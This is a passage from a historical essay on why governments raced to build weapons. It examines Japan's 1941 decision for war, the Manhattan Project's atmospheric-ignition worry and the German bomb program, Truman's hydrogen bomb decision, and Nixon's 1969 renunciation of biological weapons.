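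Some of the evidence fits this. Political violence was a danger in Japan, and in August 1941 an attacker tried to kill Kiichiro Hiranuma, a cabinet member. A leader who gave up China could have feared for his life as well as his office. But the leaders did not behave quite as the idea predicts. Konoye had led the country into the war in China, which by Prorok's reasoning gave him a strong motive to gamble. Yet he was the one who wanted concessions, and he resigned when he lost the argument. Tojo himself proposed that the whole cabinet resign and that an imperial prince take over and start afresh.

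The greater defeat also left the leaders worse off than a smaller one would have. Konoye killed himself in 1945 when the Allies ordered his arrest, and they hanged Tojo in 1948. Gambling for resurrection fits the army as an institution better than it fits the leaders. Tojo said that keeping troops in China was "the life of the Army", so withdrawal threatened its standing directly. But a naval war with the United States might go well, and if it did not, the failure would be the navy's.

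### Whether withdrawal was as bad as the leaders held

All three explanations depend on the leaders seeing withdrawal as a terrible loss, and the leaders had some reason to see it that way. At the last imperial conference Yoshimichi Hara, the president of the Privy Council, said that if Japan gave in, it would lose what it had gained from its wars with China and Russia and from seizing Manchuria. Withdrawal would also have left Japan dependent on the United States, which had just shown it could cut off Japan's oil. Record thinks no great power would have accepted this, and concludes that for Japan even a lost war was preferable to "humiliation and starvation".

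But humiliation and starvation would have followed from different choices. If Japan stayed in China without starting a wider war, it would keep its pride for a time while its economy ran down. If it withdrew, it would be humiliated, but trade would resume. By treating the two as one outcome, the leaders, and to some extent Record, made the alternative to war look worse than it was.

The empire was also worth less economically than the army believed. Even before the war in China, about 86% of Japan's imports in 1936 came from outside its own bloc of Japan, Manchuria and China, according to Kobayashi's figures. The war then used up the foreign currency that paid for these imports. Leaving China would have released hundreds of thousands of soldiers to face the Soviet Union, which the army regarded as its main enemy. This was one reason the General Staff wanted to wind the war down in 1938.

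The terms may also have been less harsh than the leaders feared, at least before Hull's note. Konoye believed that in September the Americans objected more to how Japan wanted to station troops in China than to their presence. He may have been too hopeful, since the American memorandum of 2 October criticized the stationing of troops again. It is also unclear whether Hull's "China" included Manchuria. Kobayashi assumes that it did because Tojo said so at his trial, where he had a strong reason to make the American terms look impossible. To gain time, the chiefs of the American army and navy were willing to return to the situation before July, with Japan out of southern Indochina and oil shipments resumed. Roosevelt's government never offered this, and Record blames American inflexibility for much of what followed.

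By the end of the war, Japan had lost about three million people and its whole empire, including Korea and Taiwan, which nobody had asked it to give up in 1941. It then grew rich without an empire. Its leaders could not have counted on this in 1941, because it depended on American markets and protection that came only with the Cold War. But even without foreseeing it, they could know that in defeat Japan would lose everything it would lose by withdrawing, and much more.

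Only placing a very high value on honor could close that gap. Record quotes Nagano as telling an imperial conference in September that Japan would rather go down fighting than surrender without a struggle. But Nagano's prepared statement of 6 September does not include this, and it urged the government to avoid war if it could. Tojo came closer to the sentiment when he told Konoye that a man must sometimes risk his life in one leap. Konoye replied, much as Arendt later would, that a person might do that once or twice for himself, but not with the lives of a hundred million people.

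## The atomic bomb project, 1942 to 1945

Less than a year after Konoye refused to gamble with a hundred million lives, a small group of American physicists wondered whether their work might put everyone's life at risk. They were working on what became the Manhattan Project, the American effort, with British help, to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. One of the project's leaders reportedly named the highest risk of global catastrophe he would have accepted. The project also continued after the race with Germany, the main reason for it, had ended.

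### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, needs enormous heat. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists in Berkeley were discussing whether the heat of a fission bomb could start fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Hans Bethe, recalled in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Edward Teller came in one day and asked whether a bomb might also start fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

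Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains that the reaction had looked possible only because Teller started from very cautious assumptions. At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

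Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a 1946 report, LA-602. A fire keeps going only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. In very hot air, fusing nuclei would produce heat, and electrons would lose it by giving off radiation as they fly past nuclei. The radiation would escape because the air is transparent to it. They compared the two rates at different temperatures. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided. Even with these assumptions, the air always lost heat faster than it produced it.

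The margin of safety narrowed at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then being considered could heat enough air that far. The report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, put the required bomb size at over 1,000 cubic meters, the volume of a cube ten meters high. Even with a bomb that large, the escaping radiation would take extra energy from the electrons it struck, an effect Compton had discovered.

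LA-602 allowed a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out this remaining doubt in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, although he finds the argument convincing.

### Compton's limit

The story reached a wide audience in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Compton's remark that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind comes from this interview. But Buck also reported that he would have stopped the project only if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

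Taken literally, the first statement rules out any risk, while the second allows a tiny one. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. If the bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points, someone applying Compton's limit in an expected-value calculation would have to regard the end of humanity as about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. A leader who valued defeat at −60 and catastrophe at −100 would accept up to a 6% risk for the same benefit, which is 20,000 times Compton's limit.

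Probably no one applied this limit during the war. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". In the 1970s, after another physicist repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe had written that ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to state, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

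On the other hand, as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, even though it made him look willing to risk humanity's survival, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say it. The two accounts are compatible if Compton named the figure in 1959 to show how small a risk he would have tolerated. The figure would then be evidence of his values, but not of a rule that governed the project.

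Bethe's reply also leaves out the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Ord compares their work with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons, but the bomb produced three times that. They had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, and it released more energy than the form they were relying on. The comparison is imperfect, since LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger, while the Castle Bravo figure was a best estimate. But exaggerating known reactions gives little protection against one that everyone has overlooked. If there was one chance in a thousand of a serious error, and one in a thousand that such an error concealed a real danger, the total risk was one in a million. That is close to Compton's limit, and nobody could have shown with confidence that the risk was that low.

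Wartime secrecy also meant that nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations. Ord adds that the scientists had a motive to accept a reassuring answer, because the bomb would greatly benefit their country. He suggests that a second team could have studied the problem independently, or that a group could have had the job of making the strongest case against going ahead.

Before the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was annoyed at first but later decided that Fermi had calmed people's nerves. Bethe worried instead that the bomb would fizzle. But James Conant, one of the project's senior advisers, wrote that the flash lasted so long that for a moment he thought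 the atmosphere had caught fire.

Ord notes that a German test could have caused the same disaster. If the danger had been real, supporters of racing could have argued that stopping the American project was pointless because Germany would take the risk anyway. But Germany never came close to testing a bomb, so American restraint would have removed almost all of the danger.

### Germany's decision not to build a bomb

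The fear of a German bomb had an obvious basis. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin in late 1938, and the German army started a uranium project in September 1939. The historian Houghton describes a belief among Americans that Germany was well ahead.

The German army began to lose interest before the American project was fully under way. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programs, reports that on 5 December 1941 the army warned its uranium researchers that it could justify the work only if a practical use was certain in the foreseeable future. On 16 December it decided to cut funding sharply and return the project to a civilian research council. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* explains that Germany had seen no need for a new weapon while it was winning quickly. Once the conflict became a war of attrition, the army asked its scientists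 when they could deliver a bomb. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take huge resources and a long time. The army then decided against moving from laboratory work to industrial production.

The question came up again in June 1942, when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* recounts that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, expressed skepticism, and that Germany then abandoned the idea of a bomb. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put the cost of the V-2 at two billion marks and the budget for nuclear research at about ten million. The United States formally established the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and spent two billion dollars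 on it.

A version of Teller's worry also came up in Germany. Speer later wrote that Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a star. But Speer also remembered Hitler joking about it, and Inside Science attributes Germany's decision to stay out of the race largely to logistics. There is little reason to think that fear of a global disaster was the cause.

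Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb program never started, because the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function. The historian Mark Walker thinks they achieved about as much as the Americans until the summer of 1942. Walker and Popp's group agree that Germany never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

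According to Walker, Heisenberg sought support by telling German leaders that their country had to continue its research because the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The argument secured money for laboratory work but did not start a race, because the army had already judged that the research could not affect the outcome of the war. German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the American project was.

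The Americans knew equally little about Germany's decision. Groves sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the team captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called this evidence "irrefutable". By the time Alsos found the documents, the United States had spent more than two years racing a country that had dropped out. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

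### Why the work went on

One scientist is known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British team there early in 1944, hoping to help deter Hitler from using a bomb. In a 1985 essay, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, he wrote that the size of the American effort had already made him doubt that Germany could finish first. His doubt was sensible, because the difficulties of one's own project are evidence about a rival's. He stayed for some months anyway because, he later explained, the Germans might have found a shortcut. When he heard late in 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

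Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than his essay suggests. In *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. A dispute over French scientists had given the British a reason to remove team members who were not British citizens, and Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality. He also had a wife in occupied Poland, and he acknowledged that the personal matters he had left out of his story were not unimportant. But in e-mails to a writer for The New York Review of Books shortly before his death in 2005, he gave the same main reason for leaving as he had in the essay.

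Rotblat had talked to colleagues about why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought they should wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

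Saving American lives was a serious reason to continue, but it had nothing to do with a race. According to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Many people there had helped to build the weapon as a deterrent, but their government now intended to use it first.

Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the project. Security officials had forbidden him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. Because this secrecy kept his resignation from influencing others by example, the case gives only weak support to those who thought that a personal stand would achieve nothing.

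Germany may never have been Groves's only reason for building the bomb. Rotblat recalled him saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. In 1954 Groves testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after taking charge in 1942. He said this at the height of the Cold War, when it was useful to have distrusted the Soviets early, but it makes Rotblat's story more believable. By July 1945 the Soviet Union had also become a reason to hurry. President Harry Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* explains that if Groves had postponed the test, Truman would have begun the talks without knowing whether he had a bomb.

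The money already spent added to the pressure to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official who soon became secretary of state, warned President Roosevelt that the cost was approaching two billion dollars with no assurance of success, and that failure would lead to relentless investigation. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled Byrnes asking him that spring how Congress would pay for more atomic research if it saw no results from what it had already spent. The money was a sunk cost for the country, but a working bomb could still save the reputations of the officials who had spent it in secret.

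There was also a rational reason to finish, because most of the construction was over when Alsos reached Strasbourg. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and the first of three large plutonium reactors had started up that September. Ending the war sooner, or impressing Stalin, might not have justified starting such an expensive project in 1942, but either could justify finishing one that was nearly complete. Evidence that a rival has stopped is therefore much less likely to end a project once most of the work is done.

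Szilard had done as much as anyone to persuade the American government to start the bomb project. In July 1945 he organized a petition in which 70 scientists asked the government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before using the bomb, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Ord describes the petition as well thought out, but it failed. The project had already built a bomb, so the petition could only address how to use it. The scientists who had put off the debate until after the test had three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

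### Whether the fear was reasonable

The Americans' fear of a German bomb was mistaken from 1942 onward, but not necessarily unreasonable. Walker's view that the two sides had similar results until the summer of 1942 suggests that the physicists had good grounds for worry. Even Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started an aggressive program by mid-1940, and an outsider in 1942 could not have known that it had not done so. Groves also worried that the Nazis might speed up production by using forced labor and ignoring safety.

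The project could be worthwhile even if a German monopoly on the bomb was unlikely. If such a monopoly would have been ten times as bad as the total cost and harm of building an American bomb, and an American bomb would have prevented it, the project was worthwhile if the chance of a German monopoly was above 10%. Many well-informed people in 1942 would have put the chance higher than that. But the same reasoning did not justify continuing once Alsos had found that the chance was almost zero. It also implies that reliable information about Germany would have been very valuable in 1942, before the United States had committed most of the money.

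Few people considered at the start that the project might help another country build a bomb. Soviet spies obtained many of its secrets, including the design of the plutonium bomb, and Ord concludes that the scientists' work sped up the Soviet program considerably. After overestimating Germany, which was not racing to build a bomb, the Americans underestimated the Soviet Union, which was. According to Houghton, American experts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have a bomb before 1953. It tested one in August 1949, and within months the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb.

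## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb

On 3 September 1949 the US Air Force learned that a weather plane on patrol between Japan and Alaska had picked up unusual radioactivity. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Air Force then sent every available plane to collect more samples. Analysts found fresh fission products in them, and on 23 September President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Four months later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.

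The weapon, then called the "Super", would use a fission bomb to ignite a mass of deuterium. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no upper limit, and scientists expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs. Nobody yet knew how to make one work. Truman apparently knew nothing about the idea until October 1949, when Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, raised it with a friend on the White House staff. Strauss believed the United States could regain its absolute superiority only through a "quantum jump" in weapons technology. Truman wanted him to bring the question to the White House quickly.

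### Two reasons for holding back

The AEC consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met over the last weekend of October with Robert Oppenheimer as chairman. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse such an effort. They still supported work on other nuclear weapons, recommending a study of how to produce more material for fission bombs and favoring more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

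The members gave their reasons in two annexes. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wrote in the majority annex that a super bomb "should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide. They hoped that the United States could set an example by refusing to build one. They also made a military argument that did not depend on the Soviets following the example. If the Soviets used a Super, they wrote, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs about as effectively as with a Super of its own.

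Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger moral language in the minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their proposal left more room to change course. They wanted Truman to declare that starting such a program was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop these weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. Hewlett and Duncan presume that Fermi and Rabi would reluctantly have supported development if other countries refused the pledge.

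Fermi and Rabi's plan suits a stag hunt because it made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. The majority wanted the United States to hold back unconditionally, which was safe only if atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

Oppenheimer had taken a milder view nine days earlier, when he wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". During the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, a lawyer asked him whether the majority annex had opposed only a crash program. According to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he answered, "No. It opposed the program."

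### The case for building it

The commissioners split three to two against the Super. The chairman, David Lilienthal, sent their views to Truman on 9 November. He reported in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) that all five agreed that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon about as quickly as the Americans, and that the United States could detect the first Soviet test. They also agreed that by 1956 Supers might not greatly increase the area that American bombers could destroy.

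Strauss was in the minority and wrote to Truman separately. He thought that if the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily become the only country that had it. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation. He added that if the United States later changed its mind, the reversal might suggest hostile intent. He also thought a Soviet program might already be well advanced.

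Edward Teller had been interested in the Super for years and now lobbied for it in Washington and at Los Alamos. He admitted that all the work so far was theoretical and that even successful experiments in 1951 would not prove a weapon was possible, but he put the chance of success above 50%. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, thought Teller's enthusiasm was overriding his scientific judgment.

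The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. The first claim is about how bad it would be to fall behind, and the second is about what the rival will do.

In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, Senator Brien McMahon agreed with opponents of the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, that arms races lead to war. He thought that if war came after the Soviets had built up a nuclear stockpile, Western civilization might well crumble whoever won. But "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain", he wrote, whereas getting it first would give the United States a chance of saving itself.

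This comes close to the strict form of the puzzle, in which someone who expects disaster still chooses to race. McMahon's conclusion follows from his beliefs, but those beliefs were extreme. After a meeting with him, Lilienthal noted that McMahon regarded war with the Soviet Union as inevitable. Someone who thought deterrence might last would have had much less reason to believe that a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe.

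McMahon also accused the Super's opponents of contradicting themselves. He asked why they singled the weapon out if it could do no more than existing bombs, and argued that if it was vastly more destructive, it would surely be decisive in war. But a weapon can be much worse for humanity without being much more useful militarily. By McMahon's figures, Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad 110, so if a bomb devastated 1,000 square miles, most of that area would lie outside either city. McMahon replied that there were other targets, including fleets, armies and oil fields. Fermi thought the number of suitable targets was limited.

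### Seven minutes at the White House

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. They met only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so strongly at the first meeting that Acheson decided to negotiate with each separately. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two later presidents, examined what followed Truman's request in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books.

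The people best placed to judge how much the weapon would add to American security gave the question little attention. Manley complained that the military had seen no need for a Super before the Soviet test and was now avoiding any precise estimate of its value. Paul Fine, on the AEC's staff, calculated that unless Supers were very large, they would devastate hardly more area than fission bombs made with the same materials and facilities. The Defense Department's first draft of a working paper mostly repeated the Joint Chiefs' conclusions.

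Secrecy made it harder for others to assess the decision. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. A senator had mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television in November, and by mid-January newspapers were discussing it. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could limit his choices. By 19 January he was already saying that a paper by the Joint Chiefs "made good sense".

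On 31 January the three advisers recommended that Truman go ahead. Lilienthal began to explain his regrets, but Truman cut him short and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they all nodded, he said, "In that case, we have no choice. We'll go ahead." Bundy takes this account from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson. A blog article from Oxford University Press quotes Truman as asking "What the hell are we waiting for?" and reports that Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Truman had largely made up his mind before the meeting.

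That day Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The order might have allowed a later decision against building the weapon even if it proved feasible. The paper that the advisers brought to Truman included a passage on whether a program to test feasibility would prejudge that decision. The passage is preserved in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper that followed from the meeting. But as a concession to Johnson, Acheson had removed a paragraph that explicitly reserved the decision for later. In March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

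### Whether American restraint would have stopped the Soviets

Truman's advisers were right that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. A group of Soviet physicists under Igor Tamm had already begun work on one in 1948. Soviet scientists knew about the possibility from their own research, from occasional American public statements and from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Bundy found no evidence that Stalin's government ever hesitated.

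Andrei Sakharov, who joined Tamm's group in 1948 and became one of the Soviet bomb's main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have pressed on even if the Americans had held back. He thought it would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity. Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed judgment rather than a record of the regime's plans. But it fits the other evidence and closely matches what Strauss predicted in 1949.

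The majority's hope of leading by example therefore looks unrealistic. It depended on a Soviet leader finding American restraint reassuring and giving up a program already under way. Acheson asked Oppenheimer and Conant why they expected this, and according to Bundy neither ever gave a solid reason.

### A ban before the first test

Sakharov was judging what the Soviets would have done if the United States had stopped on its own. An agreement to give up testing would have offered them something in return, because it would have bound the United States too. Bundy thinks Fermi and Rabi's pledge could easily have become a ban on thermonuclear tests. Neither country could be sure its weapon worked without testing it, and a large test would be hard to hide, so the ban would not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil.

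McMahon dismissed the pledge as "a mere paper pledge." He had heard that distant instruments would not detect the deuterium and tritium (another heavy form of hydrogen) left by a fusion explosion. But a Super needed a fission bomb to ignite it, and American planes had just detected debris from a Soviet fission bomb. McMahon also conceded that the blast of a full-scale Super would be hard to miss.

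Several supporters of the Super also wanted to approach the Soviet Union. Strauss and his fellow commissioner Gordon Dean suggested holding secret talks on international control first, then developing the weapon if the talks failed. McMahon urged Truman to address the United Nations. These supporters wanted stricter controls than Fermi and Rabi did, and the Soviets had repeatedly rejected such controls since 1946. Even so, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the weapon.

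Proposing a ban need not have done much harm to the American program, because scientists could have continued their theoretical work during the talks and no full-scale device was ready to test until 1952. Even if the talks had caused a short delay, the benefit of a lasting ban to the United States might have far outweighed the harm from the delay. If the benefit was ten times as large as the harm, the offer needed only a one-in-ten chance of success to be justified. The commissioners had also pointed out that the United States might be more vulnerable to Supers than the Soviet Union, because a ship could carry one into an American harbor.

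Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, revived the idea in early 1952. He wanted to postpone the first full-scale test and seek an agreement with the Soviets to hold no such tests. He later testified that the agreement would have been self-policing, because each side would immediately know if the other broke it. Bush took his case as far as Acheson, who would not try to stop a program with so much technical success and political support. The Defense Department was pressing for more. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, the acting secretary of defense, called for officials to re-evaluate the effort because recent developments were "so significant".

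For Bush's plan to work, Stalin would have had to accept it, and each side would have needed confidence in its own ability to detect tests. The two governments would also have had to agree on what counted as a thermonuclear test. Fission bombs can use a small amount of fusion fuel to increase their power, and the advisory committee itself supported work on these "boosters". In November 1952 the United States tested a fission bomb with a yield equivalent to about 500,000 tons of TNT. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested the following year, had a slightly smaller yield. A limit on the size of explosions would probably have been easier to enforce than a ban on fusion.

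The United States would also have had to give up a test that it was months from carrying out, a larger sacrifice than in 1950, when nobody knew how to build the device. Bundy objects that nobody presented the option to Truman. He does not claim that Stalin would have agreed to it at either time.

### Whether building it second meant defeat

Even without a ban, the United States might have been able to wait until the Soviets tested a weapon. The main tests took place over three years:

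| Date | Country | Device | Yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", a full-scale device far too bulky to serve as a practical weapon | 10 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A smaller device that got much of its energy from fission | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo, a design that aircraft could carry | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet superbomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 |

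Strauss later said that if the United States had started only after a successful Soviet test, the Soviets might not have given it time to catch up. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he defended the advisory committee's position as basically correct. According to Bundy's summary, York concluded in a later book that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to develop weapons essentially equal to the Soviet ones, and their much larger stock of fission bombs would have protected them in the meantime.

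The dates allow a rough check of York's conclusion. The Americans tested Mike 33 months after Truman's announcement. If they had started from the same position in August 1953 and taken as long, they would have tested a similar device in May 1956, six months after the Soviet superbomb. They took 49 months to produce a bomb that aircraft could carry, so on the same assumptions they would have had one in September 1957, almost two years after the Soviets. The second gap makes York's conclusion look a little optimistic.

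But a later start might not have meant repeating every step. Much of the original time went into a design that did not work, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a better one until early 1951. Theorists might have found it without a crash program, though perhaps later. York's alternative would have been safest if the United States had kept up its theoretical research and its ability to detect Soviet tests.

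It also required American atomic bombs to remain a credible deterrent. McMahon estimated that about 23 fission bombs could destroy as much area as a Super that devastated 150 square miles. At that rate, about 35 fission bombs would have covered all of Moscow and Leningrad, and the United States already had well over a hundred in 1949. McMahon worried that an attacker with hundreds of fission bombs could use a few Supers on cities and save the fission bombs for the air bases from which the other side would retaliate, but the Soviet Union was years away from having that many.

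Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that no president could have followed the advice without severe political damage if the Soviets had then tested first. In early 1950 Truman's opponents were already blaming his administration for the communist victory in China, so being second could have hurt him politically a great deal even if it put the country in little danger. York's plan required a president who could explain to voters in advance why a Soviet lead would not be decisive, which would have meant revealing more about the American stockpile than Truman was willing to.

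For three years after the United States tested Mike, the Soviet Union had no superbomb of comparable design, yet the United States neither attacked it nor forced it to submit. This doesn't prove that the Americans would have been equally safe if the Soviet Union had been first, since they had less reason to trust Stalin than he had to trust them. But Stalin or his successors would still have had to threaten a country that had far more atomic bombs than they did.

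The case for racing to build the hydrogen bomb depended on two separate claims, that the Soviet Union would build it and that the United States would lose if the Soviets built it first. The first claim was true, but the evidence for the second was much weaker, and Truman did not ask about it before he concluded that he had no choice.

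## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In 1969 Richard Nixon's advisers considered what the United States would lose if only the Soviet Union had biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. Truman had not asked the same question about the hydrogen bomb when he ordered work on it almost twenty years earlier. Most of the advisers thought the United States would lose very little. On 25 November Nixon announced that the country would give up its biological weapons, without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union secretly continued to develop its own.

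### What the United States had

The American program dated from the Second World War. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson said in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that by the late 1960s the program had ready a lethal weapon based on the bacterial disease tularemia, a virus meant to disable people rather than kill them, and fungi for destroying crops. In 1968 the Army tested its weapons in the Pacific on caged animals on the decks of ships. The weapons infected monkeys very effectively, and a modest number could cover a large area.

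The arsenal was small. At a National Security Council meeting on 18 November, a week before the announcement, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stockpile came to pounds, not tons. He must have meant germs for use against people, because the military was replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop fungus, every year. Wheeler also said that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but that reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes of the meeting in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*.

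### The case for stopping

The pressure for a review came mostly from controversy over chemical agents. Critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, an Army nerve gas test had killed thousands of sheep in Utah, and nerve agent had injured American soldiers on Okinawa. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review, which would be the government's first in more than 15 years.

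In October the National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The weapons were too slow for retaliation, and their effects were hard to predict and to confine to a target. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, estimated that a disease might take two weeks to appear and that striking back might take another two. Biological weapons would also add little to the destruction in an all-out nuclear war.

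The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A paper that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, prepared for the November meeting included this argument, and Laird told the meeting that biological weapons had no deterrent value of their own.

Meselson gives a third reason, the fear of teaching poorer states to make a cheap weapon. Developing biological weapons took hundreds of millions of dollars and thousands of technical staff, but a nuclear program took far more. The United States could already destroy whole countries, so pioneering a cheaper method would mostly help others threaten it. Meselson recalls this as one of the main arguments in the papers Nixon received. But it is missing from Kissinger's list of arguments for the meeting, and Meselson was not neutral. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* credits him with a key role in persuading Kissinger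 and Nixon.

Only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. Wheeler, their chairman, argued that the program cost little, that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe for the United States, and that nobody could verify what the Soviets had. But later in the meeting he said the military felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research program aimed at defense, which is roughly what Nixon's decision gave him.

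The renunciation did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union. An American intelligence estimate of February 1969 had reported recent evidence that the Soviets were developing biological weapons, though not enough to judge the types or quantities. Nixon's government also still accepted the logic of matching a rival. It kept its chemical weapons to deter the Soviets from using theirs, and gave up only the weapons that most of his advisers considered useless.

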